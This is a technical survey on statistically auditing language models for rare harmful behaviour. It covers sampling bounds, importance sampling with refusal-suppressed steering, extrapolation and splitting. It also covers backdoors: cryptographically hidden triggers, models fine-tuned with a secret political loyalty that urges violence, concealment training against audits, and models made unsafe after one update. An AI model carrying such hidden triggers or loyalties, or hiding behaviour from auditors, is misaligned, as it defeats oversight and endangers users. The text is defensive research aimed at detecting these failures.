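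An auditor can sometimes detect that someone has altered the weights by using prompts without the trigger. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on code and could detect the change more than half the time after 42 training steps, using only prompts from Wikipedia. But a harmless update would set off the same alarm. And if a provider switched to an unsafe model only when a request contained the trigger, prompts without it would go to the genuine model and the auditor would find no change.

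Token probabilities reduce the number of responses an auditor needs for each prompt, but not the number of prompts needed to come across a trigger. If 0.1% of prompts contain the trigger and it works 10% of the time, an auditor who only reads sampled text needs 29,956 responses for a 95% chance of detection. An auditor who can compare token probabilities with those of a clean copy running on the same software could notice the difference the first time the trigger appears, and would then need 2,995 prompts for the same chance.

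## Estimating failure rates too small to observe

One harmful response can be enough to detect a failure, but measuring how often the failure happens takes many more. If a model fails with probability p and the auditor draws n independent responses, the number of failures has a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). Dividing by the average number, np, gives the standard error of the estimated rate as a fraction of p:

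√((1 − p)/(np)).

Estimating a small failure rate p with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100/p responses, which contain about 100 failures on average. That is a million responses for a failure rate of 0.01%, and 100 million for a rate of one in a million.

A sample much smaller than the inverse of the failure rate usually contains no failures and gives an estimate of zero. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) was the first systematic study of this problem for language models. Wu and Hilton gave small models random strings of tokens and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next one. They used about 4.3 billion random inputs to find tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5, then tested methods for estimating those probabilities with only 65,536 runs of the model. Later work has studied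 whole responses and larger models, mostly with importance sampling, tail extrapolation or multilevel splitting.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the auditor draws responses from a different model that fails often, called the proposal, and corrects for the difference. Let m(x) be the probability that the audited model gives response x, and g(x) the probability that the proposal gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Then

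p = Σ m(x) h(x) = Σ g(x) × [m(x)/g(x)] h(x).

The last expression is an average over responses from the proposal. To estimate it, the auditor samples responses from the proposal, gives each harmful one a score of m(x)/g(x) and each harmless one a score of zero, and averages the scores. This estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every harmful response that the audited model can.

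Suppose there are only two possible responses, one harmful and one harmless. The audited model gives the harmful one with probability p = 0.01%, and the proposal gives it with probability r = 50%. Each harmful response scores 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the average score is 0.5 × 0.0002 = 0.0001, as it should be. The variance of one score is

r(p/r)² − p² = p²(1 − r)/r,

so the standard error after n responses is √((1 − r)/(rn)) as a fraction of p. This is the formula for plain sampling with r in place of p. The auditor needs only 100 responses for a standard error of 10%, compared with a million from the audited model.

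In this example the auditor has to know p to calculate the score, so there is nothing left to estimate. With a real language model, the auditor can calculate the probability of any one response, but there are far too many possible harmful responses to add up all their probabilities. Importance sampling estimates that sum. The ideal proposal would produce only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the audited model does, and every score would then equal p.

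A proposal can be badly misleading if it rarely produces some of the audited model's failures. Suppose the audited model gives instructions for fraud in 0.005% of responses and writes threats in another 0.005%. The proposal gives fraud instructions in half of its responses but writes a threat only once in a billion. An auditor who draws 500 responses from the proposal will almost certainly see no threats and report a failure rate of about 0.005%, half the true figure, with an apparent standard error of less than 5% of the estimate. The method is still correct on average because about one audit in two million includes a threat and produces an estimate of about 100, far above the maximum possible probability of 1.

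Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) produced a milder version of this error in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* by changing the definition of failure after sampling. They built a proposal to estimate how often a small story-writing model would write a highly toxic story, then reused its samples for a broader definition of toxicity. The true rate under the broader definition was 0.029%, but the reused samples gave 0.012%, because the proposal had concentrated on the most toxic stories and produced too few of the less toxic ones that the broader definition also included.

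### A steered model as the proposal

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies importance sampling to five open models with safety training. The team first sent each model 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. They compared a single response, generated by always choosing the most likely token, with 10,000 randomly sampled ones.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
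|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of this increase could come from mistakes by the judge, a small language model. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless responses, 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful response even if none did. The judge must have been more accurate than that on Olmo's responses, since it flagged at least one response for only 17.9% of requests. Most of the increase for the two Llama models is therefore real, unless the judge was much less accurate on their responses.

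To make a proposal, the team steered each model towards compliance by altering its internal activations:

1. They recorded the model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with refusal.
2. They removed part of the activations along this direction while the model wrote its response, which made it refuse less often.
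3. They kept the steered model close to the original by blending the two models' token probabilities, and by switching back to the original after a certain number of tokens.
4. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the strength of the steering, the blend and the switching point.

The blending ensures that the proposal can produce anything the original can. Stronger steering produces more harmful responses, but it also makes them less typical of the original model, so the scores vary more.

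This method matched the estimates from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. It could estimate rates of around 0.01% from 500 responses, whereas 500 plain samples would contain no harmful response 95% of the time. The evidence is weakest for the lowest rates, because at 0.01% even the 10,000 reference samples contain only one harmful response on average, and none 37% of the time. The comparison also left out every request for which the reference estimate was zero. The method gave similar reductions in sample size for flattery and made-up facts in response to ordinary questions, especially where these were rare.

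The method requires the model's weights, both to steer it and to calculate the probabilities. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, avoid the need for a steered model by multiplying the probability of each whole response by an exponential factor that favours high or low values of a score, such as reading difficulty. They sample from the new distribution with a random walk. At each step, the model rewrites the current response from a random point onwards, and they use a rule based on the score to keep or reject the new version. They combine samples taken at several strengths of the factor to estimate the original probabilities. They demonstrated the method on a model with only eight million parameters, because a random walk needs very many responses.

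An accurate rate for one prompt may also be far from the rate for similar prompts. The team that steered the five models used another model, Grok-3, to reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each. Llama 3.1 8B's estimated rate of harmful responses was about one in eight million for "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" and 28% for a rewording that asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances". Plain sampling confirmed that rewording matters. With 100 responses to each of 100 requests, this model gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of their most harmful rewordings.

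### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A service that handles millions of queries will receive some that are far riskier than any in a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how risky the worst of them will be. The estimate starts from each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's response to that query shows a given behaviour.

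They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. They then assume that, among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the fraction scoring above ψ is a straight line:

ln(fraction of queries above ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries.

For example, suppose that the riskiest 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10^−6, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 10^−4. Making the queries ten times rarer has multiplied the exponent by two thirds, from −6 to −4. The straight line implies that every further tenfold increase in rarity does the same. The riskiest query in 10,000 would then have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

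The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three types. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the probability of exceeding x is

1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)) ≈ e^(−(x − μ)/β)

when x is large, where μ and β set the distribution's location and width. The logarithm of the last expression is a straight line in x. Jones and colleagues had no proof that elicitation scores follow this type rather than one of the other two. They argued by analogy with the smooth improvement of language models during training, then tested the forecasts.

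The main test used 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a language model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. To reduce computation, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability that the tested model would output one particular sentence containing the answer, which they could calculate without sampling any responses. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 queries, made from 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

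Across all test and deployment sizes, 72% of forecasts were accurate to within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can make a model look ready for release.

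A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku measured something closer to what an auditor wants to know. It sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and counted any response containing a key word from the answer. The average error in forecasting the highest elicitation probability was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. The method also correctly predicted, 75% of the time, when that probability would exceed one half.

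These forecasts assume that the test queries and the deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the test queries from past traffic or a small public trial, but people who want to misuse a model will change their queries when the first ones fail. The largest deployments in the experiments were only about a thousand times the size of the test, so a forecast for billions of queries assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the range tested.

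### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) used it to estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, would write at least 20,000 tokens in response to a random prompt. Each prompt was a string of 40 tokens generated from 200 random numbers.

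1. They sent 1,000 random prompts. The longest 10% of responses had at least 878 tokens.
2. They started from the 100 prompts behind those responses and made small random changes to their numbers, keeping a change only if the new response still had at least 878 tokens. This gave a new group of 1,000, in which the longest 10% of responses had at least 1,719 tokens.
3. They repeated the procedure from there, and the next threshold was 8,118 tokens.
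4. In the final group, about a third of the responses reached 20,000 tokens.

The estimate is the product of these fractions, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or 0.034%. Splitting used 3,700 responses. A plain sample of that size would contain only about one response of 20,000 tokens, so the standard error of its estimate would be about 90% of the true rate. For splitting, the standard error would be about 17% of the true rate if the prompts within each group were independent, but many descend from the same earlier prompt, so the real error is larger.

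The number of responses saved grows rapidly as failures become rarer. If samples are independent and a tenth of each group passes to the next, estimating a failure rate of 10^−k with a standard error of 10% of that rate takes about 900k² responses.

| Failure rate | Plain sampling | Splitting, ideal case |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−4 | 1 million | 14,400 |
| 10^−5 | 10 million | 22,500 |
| 10^−9 | 100 billion | 72,900 |

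Splitting needs only prompts and responses, so it works on closed models. In the four settings where Eshra and colleagues also ran plain sampling, the two methods' estimates agreed within the margin of error. They make no claim about accuracy at much lower rates. Their estimates are for random strings of tokens, which are nothing like ordinary requests. Using a different small model to turn the numbers into tokens changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100.

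In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested splitting on rates between 10^−9 and 10^−5, using Wu and Hilton's models and tokens. Changing a prompt one token at a time is awkward for splitting, so they worked with the model's last-layer activations. They fitted a probability distribution to the activations from random inputs. They then raised the target token's score, relative to its strongest competitor, in stages until the target became the model's top choice.

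Parulekar and Liu compared splitting with a method from Wu and Hilton that also uses activations. Wu and Hilton's method divides each activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This assumes that the parts are independent, and in practice it tends to overestimate the rarest probabilities. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting was more accurate in the one-layer and four-layer models and about as accurate in the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, Wu and Hilton's method did better because its estimates were too high.

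Both methods made large errors on individual tokens. The reference values were also uncertain, since a token with a probability of 10^−9 appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a certificate of safety. The fitted distribution may be wrong in its tails, and some activations that splitting finds may not correspond to any real text.

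Wu and Hilton found importance sampling more accurate than methods based on activations. Their importance sampling searched for inputs that made the target token the model's top choice. For the rarest tokens, it often found none and returned an estimate of zero. They adjusted all estimates before scoring them, which replaced the zeros with small positive numbers. The adjustment used the true probabilities, which an auditor wouldn't have.

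Splitting also depends on a good measure of progress towards failure. Liu and colleagues applied splitting to partly written responses. At several points in a story, they copied beginnings that seemed likely to lead to toxic endings and dropped some of the others, adjusting the weights to keep the estimate correct on average. For a prompt that produced a toxic ending in about one of every 81,000 stories, the best version needed about half as many samples as plain sampling. That version grouped early text by the model's internal activations and later text by a toxicity score. Using the toxicity score throughout took about 2.6 times as many samples as plain sampling, because the beginning of a story reveals little about how toxic its ending will be.

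Liu and colleagues ran the steered-model method on the same prompt. The spread of its estimates over 40 runs implies that it needed about 1.6 times as many samples as plain sampling. The test used only one prompt and a very small model, and a rival team ran it, but it suggests that an auditor shouldn't count on the method to cut the number of samples by a factor of 10 to 20 on a new task.

### Why the query lower bounds still hold

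As shown earlier, an auditor who samples the audited policy needs 29,956 random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure at a rate of 0.01%. Importance sampling can estimate that rate from 500 responses because they come from a model that the auditor has altered to fail often, and the auditor also knows how probable each response is under the audited model. Splitting gets its extra information from a score that rises before the failure occurs, and tail extrapolation gets it from the assumption that risk increases smoothly from one query to the next.

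An isolated trigger provides none of this information. Suppose an unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one unless the prompt contains a secret phrase, which appears in one query in 50,000 and always causes harm. A test with 900 queries would miss the phrase 98% of the time. Both models would then have the same elicitation probabilities in the test, and so the same forecast. A deployment with 90,000 queries would have an 83% chance of including the phrase.

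Splitting becomes a random search, because wrong guesses at the phrase give no clues. A steered copy of the unsafe model may produce many harmful responses to prompts without the phrase, but importance sampling would correctly show that the unsafe model itself almost never gives those responses to those prompts. To measure the harm the phrase causes, the auditor would need a proposal that generates prompts containing the phrase. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that importance sampling over inputs is at least as hard as finding an input that causes the failure.

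Limits on behavioural queries do not apply to methods that use a model's activations, and these methods can sometimes estimate a probability without finding an example. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code that looks random. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is infeasible, but treating the codes as random gives a good estimate of that code's probability, 2^−256. The same reasoning would estimate the failure rate of a model that misbehaves only when its input has that code. The estimate would be right for random inputs, but it would give no protection against an attacker who had chosen the code by hashing a phrase and could enter that phrase to trigger the misbehaviour.

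## Backdoors and hidden loyalties

An attacker can use cryptography to hide a backdoor's trigger so that even an auditor with a complete copy of the model cannot feasibly find it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved this for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly so that the model approves it, and it could sell these alterations to applicants.

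Goldwasser and colleagues define two kinds of undetectability. Both apply to auditors that are efficient, meaning their computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

- Black-box undetectability means that no efficient auditor who can only query the model can tell it from an honestly trained one.
- White-box undetectability means that no efficient auditor can tell them apart even with a full description of the model, including its weights and training data.

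Any classifier can have a black-box undetectable backdoor, with a digital signature as the trigger. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The backdoored model behaves normally unless part of the input is a valid signature on the rest. An auditor who reads the weights might notice the part that checks signatures, but still couldn't produce an input that activates the backdoor. Seeing triggers the attacker has used doesn't help, because each signature is valid only for its own message. The proof assumes, as does most of cryptography, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

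The white-box results cover only simple networks with a first layer of random weights that training doesn't change. The attacker changes only how the training program draws these weights. The proof for one type of network assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, and the proof for another assumes that it is hard to find a small, fully connected group of nodes hidden in a random graph. Neither proof covers language models, because training changes nearly all of their weights.

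### Too many samples, or no efficient test

The lower bounds in earlier sections apply to the number of samples and assume the auditor has unlimited computing power. If a policy has a cryptographic backdoor, the auditor may already have enough data to expose the backdoor but no feasible way to do the necessary computation.

Suppose a model's weights may contain one of 2^100 possible hidden patterns, and each weight sample provides 1 nat of evidence for the right one. The auditor can check the same samples against every pattern. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, the evidence for a pattern must exceed ln(2^100/0.05), or about 72 nats, so roughly a hundred samples would be enough. But checking every pattern at a billion per second would take 40 trillion years. By contrast, searching 2^100 possible triggers without clues would take an infeasible number of queries even with unlimited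 computing power.

The white-box backdoor resembles the hidden pattern. A moderate number of weight samples is enough in principle to find the pattern, but many standard families of methods probably cannot do so efficiently. For the signature backdoor, an auditor with the public key and unlimited computing power could work out a valid signature and expose the backdoor with one query.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) tested small versions of the white-box backdoor in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. In the main test, the backdoored model classified 68.8% of ordinary inputs correctly, and a clean model classified 68.4% correctly. The secret key changed 87% of the backdoored model's predictions, and nearly all of them in a later version, whereas a random key changed about half. Six statistical tests of the weights and outputs found no significant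 difference between the two models.

This shows that the backdoor works, but it is weak evidence that the backdoor is undetectable. To check that their tests were sensitive enough, Collins and colleagues compared two clean models and again found no significant difference. That comparison measures false alarms, whereas measuring power would have required a model with a difference that a good test should catch. The models were also small, with at most 128 input variables, and the lattice problem may not be hard at that size. The study also did not include an auditor who chooses queries adaptively. Collins and colleagues point out that the attacker makes the same change to every input, so someone who kept logs might notice the repetition.

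### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Instead of searching a model for triggers in advance, a defender can check each input as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse this task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function that answers yes or no.
2. One input, drawn at random from that distribution, becomes the trigger.
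3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives the opposite answer on the trigger and differs from the clean function on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which. The defender can read the whole function.

The trigger has to be chosen at random. An attacker who knew it from the start could choose a clean function that gives an odd answer on that input and then "backdoor" it by removing the oddity, and the defender couldn't tell whether an odd answer had been added or was there originally.

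A defender with unlimited computing power loses with probability at most ε times the VC dimension of the function class, up to a constant factor. The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers.

The defender runs the function on about 1/(5ε) random inputs, few enough that the two functions agree on all of them with a probability of about 80%. The defender then trains a new model on the function's answers and runs it on the suspicious input. After repeating this with fresh samples, the defender takes the majority answer from the new models and flags the input if the function's answer differs from it.

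A rarer trigger is harder to find by searching in advance, but it helps this defender because the training samples can be larger. With a VC dimension of 100 and ε of one in a million, the proof limits the defender's error to about 0.15%. But the VC dimension of a neural network generally grows with its number of parameters. If the VC dimension were a billion, the same calculation would guarantee an error below 10% only for ε below about one in 150 billion.

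The general learning method in this proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that if a class of functions can be learned efficiently, it also has an efficient defence. But no efficient defence does noticeably better than guessing for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which includes most practical programs. This result assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can feasibly tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. A defender with unlimited computing power would almost always win the same game using a moderate number of samples.

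Defence can also be much easier than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the input. Suppose a tree has 1,000 end points, all inputs are equally likely, and the clean and backdoored trees differ on at most one input in 2^60. The two trees must then apply at least 60 tests to the trigger between them, since with fewer they would differ on a larger share of inputs. At least one tree must therefore apply 30 or more. In the clean tree, fewer than one in a million random inputs take that many, so the defender can flag any input that takes 30 or more tests, without drawing any samples.

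Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for an AI system that learns to cooperate during training and stops when it no longer detects signs of training. The analogy is imperfect because nothing makes the AI system's trigger random. If ordinary training produced the problem, a new model trained from the suspect one might share it. They therefore prefer defences like the decision-tree test, which examine how the model reached its answer. A developer would also have the training records, which the defender in the game lacks.

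### A hidden loyalty in language models

A hidden loyalty can evade current behavioural audits without cryptography. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes to secretly serve a particular politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit the politician, the models encouraged the user to act, for example through violence or sabotage. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

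Each model showed the loyalty in about 70% of 200 test conversations that met the condition, but in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user held no such views and at most 1% of conversations about another politician.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models using different amounts of prior knowledge. They tried five static methods, which rely on fixed prompts, for example to question the model directly or to write the beginning of its answer for it. They also used Petri, an AI auditor that holds whole conversations with a model. The table covers the three main models.

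| What the auditor knows | Detection by static methods | Result of Petri audits |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | No loyal behaviour |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | No loyal behaviour |
| The condition that activates the loyalty | 0% | No loyal behaviour |
| The politician, but not the condition | 0% to 17% | Scores close to those of untrained models |
| Both | 18% for the 7B model | Loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits |

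The samples were small. Each static method had 30 completions per model and level of knowledge (ten prompts, each used three times), and Petri had 20 audits. Even if the completions were independent, zero detections in 30 would be compatible with a true detection rate of up to 9.5% at 95% confidence, and zero in 20 with a rate of up to 14%. The highest rate, five out of 30, could reflect a true rate from about 7% to 34%. The zeros are stronger evidence when taken together, because none of the five methods worked on any model at the three lowest levels of knowledge.

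A high rate of loyal-looking responses may not show that a model has a hidden loyalty. When Petri was given both the politician and the condition, the untrained 1.5B model produced such responses in 70% of audits, compared with 40% for the trained version. Lamerton and Roger got clearer evidence by repeating the audit with other politicians' names. For the 7B model, the static methods found loyal behaviour 18% of the time with the right politician and 4% to 8% with four others.

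An auditor could search for a loyalty by making this comparison for every plausible politician and condition. With 1,000 politicians, 100 conditions and 20 audits of each combination, the search would take two million audits.

Checking the training data was more promising. Lamerton and Roger also trained 7B models on data in which as little as 3.125% of the examples promoted the loyalty. The models still showed the loyalty in 55.5% to 64.5% of suitable conversations, and no static method detected it more than 3.3% of the time, even when the auditor knew the politician. They then asked another AI model to rate 100 random training examples from each dataset for signs of trouble. When harmful examples made up 12.5% of the data, five of the seven examples with the highest rating were harmful. When they made up 3.125%, one of three was. These counts are tiny, but finding one harmful example could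 be enough to start an investigation. An attacker might still be able to disguise the data.

### What token probabilities would reveal

Let P be the original model and Q the loyal one. On ordinary chats, D(P||Q) was below 0.006 nats per token for the models in the main experiment, and between 0.0019 and 0.0043 for the three in the table. At those rates, the divergence over a 500-token response is about 1 to 2 nats. This estimate is rough because the chain rule requires prefixes written by P, and Lamerton and Roger used prefixes from recorded chats.

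An auditor who could calculate the probability of each response under both models would need very few responses. For error limits of 5% and 1%, the data processing inequality gives a minimum of two to five, and the true number is probably not much higher.

But the auditor would learn only that the model had changed. The loyalty is almost never active in ordinary chats, so the comparison would mostly detect side effects of the training, such as slightly different word choices. To detect the loyalty itself, the auditor would have to compare the models on conversations that activate it, which requires knowing roughly what those conversations are.

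The small divergence per token doesn't rule out serious harm either. At 2 nats per response, it would allow a policy that never misbehaves to become one that misbehaves in 86% of the sampled chats. It also sets no limit on misbehaviour in kinds of conversation missing from the sample.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on a wider range of hidden behaviours. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each show one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, made-up citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They instilled each behaviour using either example conversations or invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, either with examples of concealment alone or with a tougher method that also penalised confessions. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

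The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools.

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
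| Making the model write the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The model's training mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits when the model had learned from documents and received the milder concealment training, but in only 22.2% when it had learned from conversations and received the tougher version. On these hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

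The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. With the tougher concealment training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. The agent could still chat with the model, so white-box access cannot have reduced the evidence available, but the agent used the extra evidence badly. In one case, a tool showed that a model was representing the formats of programming problems, a strong clue that it cheated on tests of its code. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of testing whether the model cheated.

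Black-box tools had similar problems. In two thirds of the audits that offered the plain text-continuation tool, the agent never used it. With Petri's summaries, the agent found the habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17, but found an exaggerated concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may use their tools better.

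Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, and wrong guesses were not penalised. The success rates therefore don't show how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model without one, so they can't be read as detection rates at a fixed false alarm rate. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, also appear in ordinary conversation and are much easier to find than a loyalty with a narrow trigger.

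### Reconstructing a trigger

An auditor who has the model itself may be able to recover a trigger from what the model memorised during training. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that does this without being given the trigger. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10^22 possible five-token triggers, so the scanner first has to narrow down the candidates.

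1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue. Backdoored models often repeat examples from their training data, including the trigger. The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. It looks for short pieces of text that recur in the output.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary prompts and scores three effects that triggers tend to have. The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the trigger, the model's next tokens become more predictable, and the normal response becomes less likely.
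4. It tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 with one that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 21%. The scanner often didn't need to reconstruct the exact trigger, because partial triggers also worked. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

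The search is feasible because the model leaks information that an auditor could not get from its responses to random wrong guesses. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner goes beyond a behavioural audit because it needs the model's files to read attention weights and output probabilities. Its last step used a different measure for each of the two kinds of backdoor, so a new kind might need a new measure. The researchers tested mainly fixed phrases and warn that context-dependent triggers may be harder to find.

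A test in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) supports that warning. The backdoor responded to users obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* used a model's internal activations to try to reconstruct triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. The methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

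Recognising a trigger in use seems much easier, as in the game that Christiano and colleagues analyse. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used the model's internal features to separate prompts with known triggers from other prompts almost perfectly. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites simple classifiers of activations that recognised when backdoored models were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 99%, and that can be trained without knowing the trigger. These results come from models with deliberately planted backdoors, and the classifiers might fail on another family of models or on a backdoor designed to evade them.

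### Models that differ only after an update

Two models can behave identically on every input and still respond differently to further training. Suppose two models each multiply their input by two weights. The first model's weights are both 1, and the second's are 10 and 0.1, so both models always output the input unchanged. A developer then trains each model for one step to output 2 when the input is 1, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1. The first model's output for that input rises from 1 to 1.21, while the second's rises from 1 to about 11.

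Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026). Under mild conditions, for any set of forbidden responses and any training data, there is a network that behaves exactly like a safe one but gives a forbidden response after a single update on that data. No number of samples taken before the update can distinguish the two. The number of forbidden responses a network can hide this way grows in proportion to its number of hidden parameters.

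They also trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B to become unsafe after one update on 32 ordinary examples. The table shows how often the Llama models responded safely to harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark, before and after one update on different kinds of data.

| Model | Before | After new examples from the same instruction dataset | After another instruction dataset | After maths problems |
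|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.5% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| Fragile | 95.4% | 9.4% | 22.3% | 92.3% |

Bakman and colleagues created this fragility deliberately and do not claim that it is common in ordinary training. The fragile models didn't behave exactly like the originals, so enough testing could in principle have revealed a difference before the update. But an attacker who knew the test questions could train the model to answer them safely while keeping it fragile.

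An auditor who has the weights, or permission to fine-tune the model, can make a trial update and test the result. The choice of training data then matters as much as the choice of prompts. The fragile Llama model would have looked almost as safe as before after a trial update on maths problems, but an update on ordinary instructions would have revealed its fragility immediately. Since the auditor can't know what data a developer will use later, it is safest to repeat the audit after every real update.

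## Setting a red-teaming budget

A developer who repeats an audit after every update has to decide how many tests to run each time. The number depends mainly on the harm rate the developer will tolerate.

### The rule of three

As with rare triggers, a policy with a harm rate of p gives no harmful responses in n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. After a clean result, the auditor can exclude every rate for which that probability is below 5%. The highest rate left is the one for which

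(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, whose formal treatment Kaur credits to a 1983 medical journal article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 520 prompts with no failure, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule's numerator becomes 4.6.

The limit means that a policy with a true rate above 3/n would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean result, which is not the same as a 95% probability that the true rate is below 3/n.

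The table applies the rule to a service that gives a million responses a day. The costs use the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which are $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A short test with 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs about five cents. A long agent session that reads a million tokens and writes 50,000 costs $10.

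| Highest tolerated harm rate | Clean tests needed | Harmful responses a day at that rate | Cost of short tests | Cost of long sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 | $14 | $3,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 | $144 | $30,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 | $1,440 | $300,000 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 10 | $14,400 | $3 million |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 1 | $144,000 | $30 million |

Even if auditors find no harmful responses in a sample as large as a day's traffic, the policy could still produce three a day. For short exchanges, finding three million realistic prompts that differ from one another and judging the answers is usually much harder than paying for the responses.

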